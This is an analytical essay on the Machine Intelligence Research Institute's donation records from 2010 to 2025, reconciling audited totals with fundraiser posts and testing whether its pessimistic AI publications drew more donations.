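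The apparent effect of the 2022 essays on MIRI's other donors can change direction depending on which of the two splits MIRI's bookkeeper used for one grant from two years earlier. Contributions in 2021, without the MKR and Buterin gifts, were $5,307,865. Subtracting the part of the Open Philanthropy grant that belongs to 2021 gives the amount from other donors. With an even split, they gave $1.46 million in 2021, and the 2022 total of $1.60 million is a rise of 10%. With the alternative split, they gave $3.85 million in 2021, and the 2022 total is a fall of 58%. The audits for 2020 and 2021, which MIRI lists on its website, are the place to look for a firmer answer, especially their notes on receivables and restricted money.

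### The fundraiser of December 2025

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) counts $1,802,437 from donors and $1,600,000 in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), for a total of $3,402,437. The audited figure of $2,289,956 for all of 2025 is $1,112,481 lower, so at least that much of the fundraiser is not in the 2025 accounts.

The audit points strongly to the match as the missing money, for three reasons.

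- SFF's match would normally go on the line for "Grants and contracts". MIRI has only $818,454 on that line for the entire year, about half of the match.
- If MIRI had booked the match but not yet received it, its accounts would show at least $1.6 million in contributions receivable at the end of December. They show $419,077.
- If SFF had paid the match before the end of the year, only $689,956 of the year's income would be left for every other donor. The fundraiser's donors alone gave $1.8 million.

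MIRI probably booked hardly any of the match in 2025. Subtracting the donors' $1,802,437 from the audited total leaves $487,519. Of the year's gifts and grants, $354,269 came with donor restrictions, and a match for a general fundraiser probably wouldn't. That leaves about $133,000 for any part of the match and all unrestricted gifts outside the fundraiser.

The donors' own money is easier to assign to a year. MIRI's first count, in January 2026, was just over $1.6 million. It later added cheques that donors had mailed by December 31, employers' matching gifts, grants from donor-advised funds and other money that arrived in early 2026 but belonged to December under accrual accounting. These additions brought the count to $1.8 million and are consistent with the rise in receivables during 2025, from $58,359 to $419,077.

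It is less clear why the match isn't in the 2025 accounts. By its own count, MIRI had raised enough from other donors by the December 31 deadline to secure the full match, so it seems to belong in 2025. The notes to the accounts don't mention the match. They also list no conditional promises, which US rules require charities to disclose, so MIRI and its auditors apparently did not treat the match as a conditional promise still open at the end of the year.

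The agreement may have required SFF to check MIRI's count before owing anything, which would be a further barrier. Or the match may not have been a binding promise. SFF mostly advises wealthy funders, who then make the grants themselves, so this could be similar to Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant. MIRI wrote in its recap that the matched donations "will bring" the total to its final level, which suggests the money was still to come and fits either explanation. A bookkeeping mistake is also possible.

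The $1.6 million match will probably appear in the 2026 accounts, although the gifts that unlocked it were made in December 2025. The recap also announced $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Good Ventures, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor who offered in January to complete the fundraiser's goal. If MIRI books all three in 2026, its contributions for that year will be at least $14.5 million.

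It is therefore sensible to keep two figures for 2025 when judging whether the book raised donations. The booked figure is $2.3 million. Counting the match in the year donors earned it raises the figure to $3.9 million, but the match then has to be subtracted from the 2026 figure.

### Using posts without spoiling the series

The accounts should supply the yearly totals, and posts should only help to explain them. Adding a gift from a post to a total that already includes it is probably the easiest mistake to make. With that settled, a few habits prevent most of the others:

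1. Count matching money once, under the name of whoever paid it, in the year in which the accounts record it. Because MIRI's list of top contributors includes matching money, a donor who gives $10,000 that a fund matches appears there with $20,000. Adding the fund's $10,000 would turn $20,000 into $30,000.

2. Keep separate columns for what a charity expects, what a funder has promised and what has arrived. During its 2019 fundraiser MIRI expected $600,000 from BERI and included it in its estimate of its reserves. The grant turned out to be $300,000. A series that took the estimate as income would have had $300,000 that never existed.

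3. Record the date of each post, the date of the figure in it and any later correction, and keep the old figure next to the new one. The 2025 fundraiser went from just over $1.6 million to $1,802,437 between January and April 2026. MIRI's recap also has two different grand totals, $3,402,437 and $3,409,437. Only the lower one equals the donations plus the $1.6 million match, so the other is probably a slip.

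4. Treat a funder's grant page as something that can change. Open Philanthropy added money to its 2019 grant to MIRI in November of that year and raised the amount on the existing page. The page's note about the change is the only sign there that one amount combines two decisions, made months apart.

5. Before adding two grants together, check that they aren't the same grant. Open Philanthropy's $7,703,750 and Good Ventures' $6,243,750 look like separate gifts in a spreadsheet, and together they would come to $13.9 million. The same risk arises in totals for the whole field. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of its $108 million to other groups, which may then report that money as their own income.

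6. Be careful with gifts around New Year. Donors gave $582,427 to MIRI's fundraiser on December 31, 2025, which is a quarter of its booked contributions for the year. If those gifts had come a day later, the 2025 figure would have been $1.7 million, with no real difference in how donors felt about MIRI or its book.

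## What did MIRI receive each year, and which gifts made the peaks?

Donors gave MIRI about $63.9 million from 2010 to 2025, 40% of it in 2021. Three donors gave 58% of the total. The peaks in MIRI's income mostly reflect decisions by very few people, although 2018 and 2025 fit that pattern less well.

### The yearly figures

The figures for 2010 to 2024 come from ProPublica, and the row for 2025 comes from MIRI's *Independent Auditors’ Report for 2025*.

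| Year | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $914,898 | $644,669 | Form 990 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $946,356 | $955,744 | Form 990 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | Form 990 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | Form 990 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | Form 990 |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 | Form 990 |
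| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 | Form 990 |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 | Form 990 |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | $5,708,399 | $3,660,550 | Form 990 |
| 2019 | $4,548,281 | $4,756,765 | $6,050,067 | Form 990 |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $7,839,756 | $7,715,556 | Form 990 |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 | Form 990 |
| 2022 | $1,598,557 | $1,906,891 | $5,329,275 | Form 990 |
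| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $1,863,044 | $6,882,810 | Form 990 |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 | Form 990 |
| 2025 | $2,289,956 | $4,582,028 | $7,655,642 | Audit |

The 2025 revenue figure follows the audit's rules, so it isn't quite comparable with the rows above it. Removing $410,584 of unrealised investment gains and adding back $131,059 of unrealised cryptocurrency losses and $25,168 of investment fees gives about $4.3 million, which should be close to the figure on the return.

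Over the 16 years, MIRI received a median of $1.6 million a year in contributions, but the average was $4.0 million because the 2021 total was so large. Its lowest year was 2024, when it received less than in 2011 but spent about seven times as much. From 2022 to 2024, donors covered only 18% of what MIRI spent. It paid for most of the rest from savings, which had reached $29.6 million at the end of 2021.

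### The years before 2010

The table leaves out 2000 to 2009 because ProPublica has no extracted figures for those years. The 2000 return should show little, since the institute began accepting donations only in April 2001. Brandon Reinhart, who was deciding whether to donate, reviewed the returns for 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI* (2011). Reinhart found that the institute relied heavily on a few people, not on the broad base of small donations Reinhart had expected. Donations rose from 2006 because of new large donors. Most of the public support in 2007 came from PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000).

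This is useful evidence for the large-gift explanation because neither rival explanation applies to 2007. Bitcoin did not exist yet, and Yudkowsky wrote his gloomy essays 15 years later.

Including the ten missing years before 2010 would not much change how concentrated the contributions were. Reinhart understood from people at the institute that 2010 had been its best year yet for donations. Even if each of those ten years had matched 2010, 2021's share of all contributions would fall only from 40% to 36%.

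The balances on the early returns are a poor guide to donations. Reinhart noticed that the 2006 return opens with $70,179 less than the institute should have had at the end of 2005. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, which reduced its assets but not its donations. For 2002 to 2004 and for 2008, the institute filed the shorter 990-EZ, which reports contributions on line 1 of Part I.

### The largest gifts

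The next table lists the early gifts that stood out at the time and, from 2013, the gifts of at least $500,000 with a public date and amount. It draws on MIRI's announcements, funders' grant pages, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology that is detailed up to November 2021.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2005–06 | Peter Thiel | $100,000 | Matching funds |
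| 2007 | Thiel, Zahra and Cartmell | $323,000 | Separate gifts |
| Winter 2010–11 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Up to $125,000 | Matching funds |
| 2013 | Jed McCaleb | $525,000 | XRP, a cryptocurrency |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | Grant |
| May 2017 | Anonymous Ethereum investor | $1.01 million | Ether |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 | Three-year grant |
| December 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | $763,970 | Ether |
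| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 | Two-year grant, including a later addition |
| Early 2019 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | $600,000 | Grant |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 | Two-year grant |
| November 2020 | Jaan Tallinn | $543,000 | Grant |
| May 2021 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $16,085,297 | 3,001 MKR |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4,378,159 | 1,050 ether |
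| December 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,600,000 | Matching funds |
| January 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | Not stated |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | Not stated |

The dates for the two 2021 gifts are the dates MIRI announced them. The MKR amount is the gift's likely value when MIRI received it, slightly above the sale price. The list is probably incomplete. For example, MIRI credits the software developer Loren Merritt with $750,000 in total but doesn't say when Merritt gave it.

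#### 2013: McCaleb's XRP

McCaleb's gift was 39% of MIRI's contributions for 2013. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* reported that it was the largest contribution MIRI had ever received. Thiel and Tallinn, a developer of Skype, were the next largest donors. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), the three gave $875,000 from March 2013 to February 2014, or 53% of everything raised in that period.

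The XRP gift probably belongs in MIRI's 2013 accounts, although Timelines dates it to about January 2014. MIRI's review of 2014 lists the five largest sources of that year's $1,237,557. They total about $1.03 million and don't include the XRP gift, which is too large to fit in the remainder. The review also calls the gift a one-time outlier and says that without it, contributions would have grown slightly from 2013 to 2014.

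#### 2017 and 2018

Contributions rose by $3.6 million in 2017, and three payments account for most of the increase. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) lists a $1.01 million Ethereum donation in May, $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy in October, and $763,970 from Buterin at the end of December. Other large gifts to the December fundraiser came from the bitcoin investors Christian Calderon and Marius van Voorden, from BERI, and from the poker players Dan Smith and Tom and Martin Crowley, according to MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018).

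The $1.25 million was the first instalment of the $3.75 million grant. MIRI almost certainly didn't record the whole grant in 2017, because the grant, the fundraiser's $2.5 million and the May gift add up to $7.3 million, well above the year's total of $5.8 million.

MIRI's 2018 income is harder to explain. Public sources account for $2.4 million: a second instalment, a $150,000 Open Philanthropy grant for retraining people to work on AI safety, and the $951,817 in MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). The other $3.2 million has no public source. MIRI may have booked the third instalment early, which would account for $1.25 million, and may have received another large anonymous gift.

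#### 2019 to 2021

Open Philanthropy was MIRI's dominant funder in 2019 and 2020. Its five grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020, including the retraining grant, total $14,756,250. MIRI's list of top contributors shows $14,758,050 from the funder, so the table probably doesn't omit a large Open Philanthropy grant.

Smaller grants in 2020 strengthen the case that MIRI split the largest of the five grants evenly between two years. Timelines lists $340,000 from SFF, Tallinn and McCaleb that spring, and $543,000 from Tallinn in November. If MIRI had booked the whole Good Ventures share in 2020, these grants and those from BERI and the Long-Term Future Fund would leave only $102,467 from all its other donors that year. Even if Tallinn's November grant didn't arrive until 2021, the other donors would have given just $645,467. An even split leaves about $1.4 million from them, which is much closer to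 what they usually give.

The MKR gift and Buterin's ether made up 79% of contributions to MIRI in 2021, or 77% if the MKR gift is counted at its sale price. MIRI received Buterin's gift the day before announcing both gifts, and said it was a surprise.

#### 2026

Moskovitz and the anonymous donor together gave $12.9 million in early 2026, more than twice the $5.7 million that MIRI recorded from all donors in the previous four years. If MIRI records both gifts in 2026, they alone will be enough to make that year the second-highest in the series.

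### Which anonymous investor gave when?

MIRI has published conflicting accounts of the MKR donor's earlier giving. Its 2021 announcement says the donor gave $1.01 million in ether in 2017. But MIRI's page listing donors of at least $500,000 has one anonymous Ethereum investor "in 2018 and 2021" and a different one in 2017. A copy of the page from November 2024 has the same wording.

The date of the $1.01 million gift is well established because MIRI announced it in July 2017, so the yearly series is the same under either account. It remains unclear whether the MKR donor made that gift and whether another investor gave a large sum in 2018.

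The order of the donor page suggests that MIRI swapped the two years. In the 2024 copy, all donors whose totals are public appear in order of size. The "2017" investor is listed between the Thiel Foundation ($1,627,000) and BERI ($1,101,000), so that person should have given more than $1.1 million, but the May 2017 gift was smaller. The order would make sense if the MKR donor gave in 2017 and 2021 and someone else gave between $1.1 million and $1.6 million in 2018. A gift of that size would also fill part of the gap in 2018, but it would have to have been in dollars, because MIRI's noncash gifts that year totaled only about $209,000. This is a guess based on the page's order, and MIRI could confirm or correct it.

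The current version of the page adds a "different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2026". The description and the entry's position, between Buterin and Tallinn, both fit the anonymous $2.9 million gift. But MIRI didn't describe that donor as an Ethereum investor when it announced the gift, so the match is an inference. The page also doesn't list every large donor separately. For example, it has no separate entry for Moskovitz or SFF.

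### The case for the large-gift explanation

The drop from 2021 to 2022 is the best evidence that a few gifts account for the swings in MIRI's contributions. Contributions fell by $24.2 million in 2022, the year of the two gloomy essays. The 2021 total included $20.5 million from the MKR gift and Buterin's ether, plus $3.9 million from half of Open Philanthropy's last grant, if MIRI did split it evenly. None of these recurred in 2022, and together they slightly exceed the drop.

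Open Philanthropy, the MKR donor and Buterin gave about $37.0 million of the $63.9 million in contributions MIRI received over the 16 years. Their share is 58%, or 56% without the $1.01 million gift of 2017. The MKR gift and Buterin's 2021 gift alone make up 32% of all contributions.

Fundraisers offer a separate check, because MIRI usually publishes the number of donors. *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) gives the number for summer 2015, and MIRI gives the number for 2017.

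| Fundraiser | Donors | Raised | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | 263 | $631,957 | $2,403 |
| December 2017 | 358 | $2,504,625 | $6,996 |
| Late 2018 | 348 | $951,817 | $2,735 |
| December 2019 | About 259 | $601,120 | $2,321 |
| December 2025, without the match | About 350 | $1,802,437 | $5,150 |

From 2017 to 2018, the number of donors fell by 3% and the amount they gave fell by 62%. Buterin's gift accounts for about half of the drop in donations, and smaller average gifts explain nearly all the rest. The 2025 fundraiser attracted about as many donors as the 2017 and 2018 fundraisers, despite a bestselling book and three years of much wider public interest in AI. MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one person in the 2025 figure, so the true number could be somewhat higher.

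MIRI relied heavily on large donors, and its review of 2014 described its mix of small and large donations as fairly typical for nonprofits of its size. This reliance makes its yearly totals hard to interpret, but it isn't evidence of anything improper.

### What remains without the three largest donors

Subtracting the known gifts from Open Philanthropy, the MKR donor and Buterin gives a rough estimate of what everyone else gave. This assumes that MIRI booked each multi-year Open Philanthropy grant in equal yearly parts, and that the $540,000 added to the 2019 grant counts toward 2019.

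| Year | All contributions | Three largest donors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | 0 | $756,002 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | 0 | $664,211 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | 0 | $1,006,055 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | 0 | $1,329,419 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | 0 | $1,237,556 |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | 0 | $1,584,114 |
| 2016 | $2,277,661 | $500,000 | $1,777,661 |
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | $3,023,970 | $2,822,481 |
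| 2018 | $5,518,515 | $1,400,000 | $4,118,515 |
| 2019 | $4,548,281 | $2,846,250 | $1,702,031 |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | $4,908,125 | $2,721,092 |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $24,315,331 | $1,455,990 |
| 2022 | $1,598,557 | 0 | $1,598,557 |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | 0 | $1,200,992 |
| 2024 | $595,907 | 0 | $595,907 |
| 2025 | $2,289,956 | 0 | $2,289,956 |

The highest year in the full series is 43 times the lowest. Without the three donors, the ratio falls to seven and the peak moves from 2021 to 2018. The exact size of that peak is uncertain because MIRI may have booked the last two instalments of the 2017 grant together in 2018, in which case the other donors gave about $2.9 million in each of 2018 and 2019.

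Averages over several years are less sensitive to this problem. Everyone else gave about $1.5 million a year from 2013 to 2016, $2.8 million from 2017 to 2020 and $1.2 million from 2021 to 2024. MIRI's other donors therefore gave the most while it was doing technical research, before any of the four pessimistic publications. These averages include some gifts large by MIRI's standards, such as BERI's $600,000 in 2019 and more than $800,000 from Tallinn in 2020.

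The three largest donors can't directly account for the two remaining changes, a 63% fall in contributions between 2022 and 2024 and a near quadrupling in 2025. The large-gift explanation fails most clearly for the 2025 rise. The December fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors, slightly more than the whole increase over 2024. Only about 50 individuals gave roughly $5,000 or more, so many of these gifts must have been smaller than that, though a few large ones could still make up much of the money.

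The fall before it may be an indirect effect of the large gifts. MIRI had more than four years' spending in reserve at the end of 2021, and it ran no formal fundraiser until late 2025. Donors also had less reason to think MIRI needed their money. According to Timelines, MIRI suggested several possible reasons for its weak 2019 fundraiser: donors believed extra money would now make less difference, they had already given in earlier years when the need seemed urgent, and MIRI's new policy of keeping most of its research private made the work hard to judge.

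If large gifts discourage small ones, the last column of the table understates what MIRI would have received without its three largest donors. Other people might have given more in 2022 to 2024 if MIRI had been short of money and had asked them.

### Why the large donors gave

Large gifts still need explaining, because a rich donor can respond to a frightening essay or a price boom just as a small donor can. Few of MIRI's largest donors have said publicly why they gave. Open Philanthropy has, and its stated reasons mostly concern research.

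When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, $500,000 in 2016, it said it was doing so "despite our strong reservations about the technical research we reviewed". Before granting MIRI $3.75 million in October 2017, it received a very positive review of MIRI's paper "Logical Induction" from a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding. The paper is about how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants to other groups in the field by then, so it worried less that funding MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

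The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amounts of the 2019 and 2020 grants. Around the same times, it also set the amounts of grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, so part of the 2020 peak comes from a committee dividing money among several organisations. All five grants came before the first of the four pessimistic publications.

MIRI's 2021 announcement gives no reason for either the MKR gift or Buterin's. This is a serious gap, because those gifts make up almost a third of the series total. The donors can't have been responding to essays that appeared a year later, but they could have been responding to Yudkowsky's earlier warnings, cryptocurrency prices, or both.

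The best evidence about less wealthy donors is from early 2014, when MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 why they gave. About 35 people replied. Nearly all said they considered MIRI's mission highly important, and about half also said they were excited about its new focus on technical research. Twenty-one had first encountered MIRI through Yudkowsky's blog posts and four through his Harry Potter fan fiction.

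So Yudkowsky's writing did bring in donors, and the critics have a point. But the blog posts were largely about how to reason well, and a reader might follow them for years before giving anything. In the same review, MIRI says it found it very hard to attract donors who had not already spent a lot of time around effective altruism, rationality or the risks of AI. If that was still true in 2023, even the most visited article on TIME's website might bring in little money at first.

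The anonymous donor's stated aim in 2026 was to complete the fundraiser's goal. MIRI's announcement gives no reason for Moskovitz's $10 million gift that year. The gift came a few months after the book, and that timing fits more than one explanation.

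## Did donations to MIRI rise after its pessimistic publications?

David Sacks made his "Doomer Industrial Complex" charge in November 2025, two months after MIRI's book came out. According to Roytburg, Sacks thinks Americans distrust AI because a few rich donors have paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. His evidence was polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this gap to show what effect the donors' money had.

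Sacks was relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. She argues that the movement works from the top down and that much of its money comes from a small circle including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. All three have given to MIRI. In *2023*, a Techdirt article from the end of that year, she quotes Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed as one of the claims that spread from the media to politicians through lobbying. She tells readers to "follow the money" and sees a well-organized operation behind the alarm. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* blames the mass media for making "AI Doomerism" mainstream.

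A reader's comment under Weiss-Blatt's article comes closer than any of this to saying that frightened readers donate. It calls AI risk "a good grift" for people who get paid to talk about it. A fair-minded critic could combine these ideas and argue that frightening claims attract journalists, the coverage makes an organisation look influential, and rich donors and worried readers then pay it to continue. If so, MIRI's income should have risen most after the op-ed and the book, which had by far the largest audiences.

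Roytburg also includes replies to Sacks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, says that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. This is a decent answer, since people who had learned their fears from donors should have the same fears. Adelstein adds that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. That is true, but it leaves open whether raising alarm brings in donations.

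MIRI is a good place to check whether donors give more in response to alarming publications, because few organisations are more alarmed about AI. By November 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $14,758,050 according to MIRI's contributor list, all of it in the years when MIRI mainly did research. By April 2026, the listed total was $15,925,143. Open Philanthropy, which Weiss-Blatt considers by far the largest funder, therefore added only about $1.2 million while MIRI was shifting from research to warning about AI. Some of that may have been for AI Impacts, a separate project MIRI has hosted. MIRI doesn't say when it received the money, but its other donors must have given somewhat less after 2021 than the yearly totals suggest.

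At the end of 2024, MIRI didn't claim to know whether its pessimism would attract donations. It wrote that its new strategy might be easier to fund than its research, because AI extinction scenarios were getting more attention and the new message was simpler, but that it might also be harder to fund, in which case MIRI would have to change its plans drastically. More than two and a half years had passed since its first pessimistic essay, so if pessimism had been bringing in a lot of money, MIRI should have noticed. A charity asking for donations has some reason to say its funding is uncertain, but 2024 was in fact MIRI's worst fundraising year since at least 2010.

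### Falling contributions and no fundraisers

Contributions to MIRI fell by 94% in 2022, 25% in 2023 and 50% in 2024. MIRI's authors published three of the four pessimistic works in 2022 and 2023, so the simplest reading is that their pessimism drove donors away.

The main objection to this reading is that MIRI wasn't asking for money. It ran no formal fundraiser between December 2019 and December 2025. MIRI (2020) described its funding situation as good, and MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) also explained that it wanted to wait until its plans were more solid before making its case to donors. MIRI planned a fundraiser for 2024 but dropped it when it found it had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

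A reader commented on the 2024 post to ask why anyone should donate to MIRI when the post gave so little detail about its work that year. A member of MIRI's communications team replied that it was reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made "a proper call for funds next year". Some donors may therefore have delayed their 2024 donations until December 2025.

The lack of fundraisers explains why contributions were low better than it explains why they kept falling. MIRI ran no fundraiser in 2022 or 2023, yet contributions were lower in 2023, the year of the op-ed. Perhaps more regular donors stopped giving as MIRI went longer without asking, which could produce a steady decline whatever MIRI published.

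MIRI's fundraisers had also been shrinking before the essays. They raised $2.5 million in 2017, $952,000 in 2018 and $601,000 in 2019, when the target was $1 million. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* suggests several reasons for the poor result, including changes to US tax law, fewer matching offers and chance, since one to four large donors tend to decide a MIRI fundraiser's outcome. No donor gave more than $100,000 that December. If MIRI had run a disappointing fundraiser in 2022, the essays would have been only one of many possible causes.

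Still, the critics' explanation doesn't obviously require a fundraiser. MIRI accepted donations throughout the gap, so a reader frightened by the TIME article could have given money right away. Contributions from 2022 to 2024 are therefore a reasonable test of whether alarm brings in money without an appeal, though a poor test of how much MIRI could have raised with one.

### The essays of April and June 2022

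Nearly all of the 94% fall comes from a few very large gifts in 2021 that nobody repeated. The change in giving by MIRI's other donors from 2021 to 2022 is more useful for judging the essays' effect. Their giving either rose 10% or fell 58%, depending on how MIRI divided Open Philanthropy's two-year grant of $7.7 million between 2020 and 2021.

The 2020 strategy update makes the 10% rise much more likely, because MIRI counts $4.38 million of support from Open Philanthropy that year in it. That is exactly half of the two-year grant plus half of the $1.06 million still due on the 2019 grant. If MIRI had counted the whole Good Ventures part of the two-year grant in 2020, the figure would have been at least $6.24 million.

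With an even split, the other donors gave $1.46 million in 2021 and $1.60 million in 2022. One or two people could account for the $143,000 difference, as could Open Philanthropy's undated $1.2 million if even an eighth of it arrived in 2022. It seems safest to say that giving stayed about the same in the year of the essays.

### Pessimism before 2022

This comparison assumes that MIRI's pessimism was news in 2022, but people who followed MIRI closely already knew about it. In December 2020 MIRI had told them that its main research programme had largely failed, and that its research leaders were "quite pessimistic" about most other proposals for aligning AI. In early September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed the prospects with an invited group, and a transcript appeared as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. MIRI summed up his view by writing that the gameboard looked "incredibly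 grim" to him.

MIRI's other donors gave about $1.5 million in each of 2021 and 2022, down from about $2.7 million in 2020. This suggests that the transcript did not make 2021 too high to serve as a baseline. If it had already prompted MIRI's followers to give more in late 2021, donations in both years should have been high compared with earlier years, and the essays could have looked ineffective even though pessimism in general had raised donations.

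Moving the starting date back to December 2020 helps the critics more. The two largest gifts MIRI had received from individuals came in May 2021, five months after it published a post saying that its research had largely failed. No other pessimistic public statement from MIRI was followed so soon by such a large sum. But the post would be a strange attempt to raise money, since it told donors that the work they had funded hadn't succeeded and that MIRI wouldn't hold a fundraiser that winter. The gifts were also made in cryptocurrency during a price boom, which could instead explain their timing.

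MIRI has published something worrying about AI in most years of its existence, so almost any good year for donations will come soon after a warning. Choosing the four publications for their alarm, before looking at the income, avoids selecting warnings because donations rose after them. These four are also the ones critics are most likely to have in mind. A critic could go back further, to 2017, when contributions more than doubled. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" among that year's publications, but MIRI credits Open Philanthropy and the cryptocurrency boom for the increase.

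### The op-ed of March 2023

The op-ed is a better test than the essays because so many people saw it and it appeared with nine months of the financial year left. Contributions fell that year from $1,598,557 to $1,200,992.

Individual donors probably gave even less than this suggests, because the audit lists all but $278,992 of the 2023 total as grants and contracts. The division is rough, since some individuals give through funds that may be included in that category. But if even a few thousand of the op-ed's readers had each sent MIRI $100, the amount outside it should have been larger. In 2024, the first full year after the op-ed, that amount fell to $173,568.

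One defence of the alarm explanation is that donors take a long time to act. Many of the donors MIRI surveyed in early 2014 had first encountered it through Yudkowsky's blog posts from years earlier. Someone who read the op-ed in 2023 could have spent two years reading about AI, become convinced of the danger, and made a first gift in December 2025. This is quite plausible, and it would mean that the op-ed prompted some of the donations that seem to be a response to the book. But if we allow delays of two or three years, a rise in almost any year would fit the explanation, so MIRI's yearly totals could hardly count against it.

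Readers may also have given to other organisations. Someone persuaded by the op-ed to donate in 2023 could easily have found a group more obviously in need of money, and MIRI's accounts wouldn't show that donation. In that case, alarm would bring money to AI safety as a whole, which would support part of Weiss-Blatt's case about the wider movement, but it would be a poor way for MIRI to enrich itself.

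### The book, before and after MIRI asked for money

The best case that a pessimistic publication increased donations is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out on September 16, 2025. MIRI began its first fundraiser in six years on December 1. Recorded contributions for the year, excluding matching money, rose from $0.6 million to $2.3 million.

The book's publicity brought MIRI little money without a formal appeal. In the 76 days between the book's release and the start of the fundraiser, the book became a bestseller, and its authors' interviews and appearances drew millions of views, according to MIRI (2025). But subtracting the fundraiser from the audited total leaves only $487,519 for everything else MIRI received in 2025. Even if all of this had arrived in those 76 days, it would be less than MIRI received in 2024.

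With an appeal, MIRI raised much more. But donors were slow to respond, according to MIRI's recap:

| Period | Given by donors, without the match | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| December 1 to 24 | $514,853 | $21,000 |
| December 25 to 31 | $1,287,584 | $184,000 |
| December 31 alone | $582,427 | $582,000 |

More than two thirds of the money came in the last week of December, over three months after the book's release. If readers had donated because the book had just frightened them, the money should have come sooner. Americans who want a tax deduction for the year have to give by December 31, and MIRI's earlier fundraisers also had late rushes. In 2017, Buterin's $763,970 arrived in late December. In 2018, MIRI described "a whirlwind of donations" in the last few days of a matching drive that supported it and other charities.

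The rush doesn't rule out the book as a reason for giving, though. A reader who decided in October to support MIRI could sensibly have waited for the fundraiser and then, like other donors, put off giving until the deadline. The daily figures show what determined when people gave, which may differ from what persuaded them to give.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching offer was another reason to give in December. In its recap, MIRI credits supporters who rallied at the end with securing the full $1.6 million. In January MIRI put the donors' total at just over $1.6 million, almost exactly where the matching stopped, although late gifts eventually raised it to $1.8 million. This could be a coincidence, but it would also make sense if many donors cared about the match and saw less reason to give once MIRI had secured it.

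### How good was the fundraiser?

MIRI's fundraiser had a goal of $6 million, including $4.4 million from donors, and a stretch target of $10 million. Donors gave 41% of the $4.4 million. With the match, the fundraiser reached 56.7% of the $6 million goal.

However, missing the $6 million target by a wide margin doesn't show that the book failed to attract donors. The target reflected MIRI's budget more than donors' enthusiasm. MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve and wanted $16 million, or two years of spending. It called the target ambitious and said it didn't know how many past funders would support its new work.

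Earlier fundraisers are a better comparison. MIRI called the 2025 fundraiser its largest ever in its recap, but that is true only if matching funds are included. The 2017 fundraiser raised $2.2 million without the match from MIRI's poker-player supporters, about $400,000 more than donors gave in 2025 before matching. The next two fundraisers raised much less. The 2018 fundraiser raised roughly $600,000 excluding matching, which made up about 37% of the total, and the 2019 fundraiser raised about $555,000 excluding Facebook's match.

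Donors therefore gave about $1.2 million more in December 2025 than in either of MIRI's previous two fundraisers. The book could have added at most roughly that much, unless the 2025 fundraiser would have raised less than the previous two without it. That is possible, because MIRI had stopped doing most of the research that its earlier donors had paid for.

Several other things could account for part of the $1.2 million:

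- The matching offer was more than five times as large as the $300,000 match of 2017.
- MIRI was short of its reserve target and said so, whereas a year earlier it had told donors that it had no urgent need of money.
- After six years without a fundraiser, some supporters may have given more than they would have given in a normal year. Six fundraisers as large as the 2019 one would have raised $3.6 million, twice what donors gave in 2025.
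- AI had become far more prominent since 2019, mostly for reasons unrelated to MIRI.

MIRI notes that cryptocurrency prices were down for much of the last quarter of 2025. This may have reduced gifts from people who hold cryptocurrency, partly offsetting any increase in donations due to the book.

### New donors

The best evidence that the book increased donations is the number of people who gave to MIRI for the first time. MIRI estimates that the fundraiser had about 350 donors, 195 of them new. The new donors gave about $685,000, or 38% of the total. That is more than MIRI received from all donors in 2024, and more than its entire 2019 fundraiser raised.

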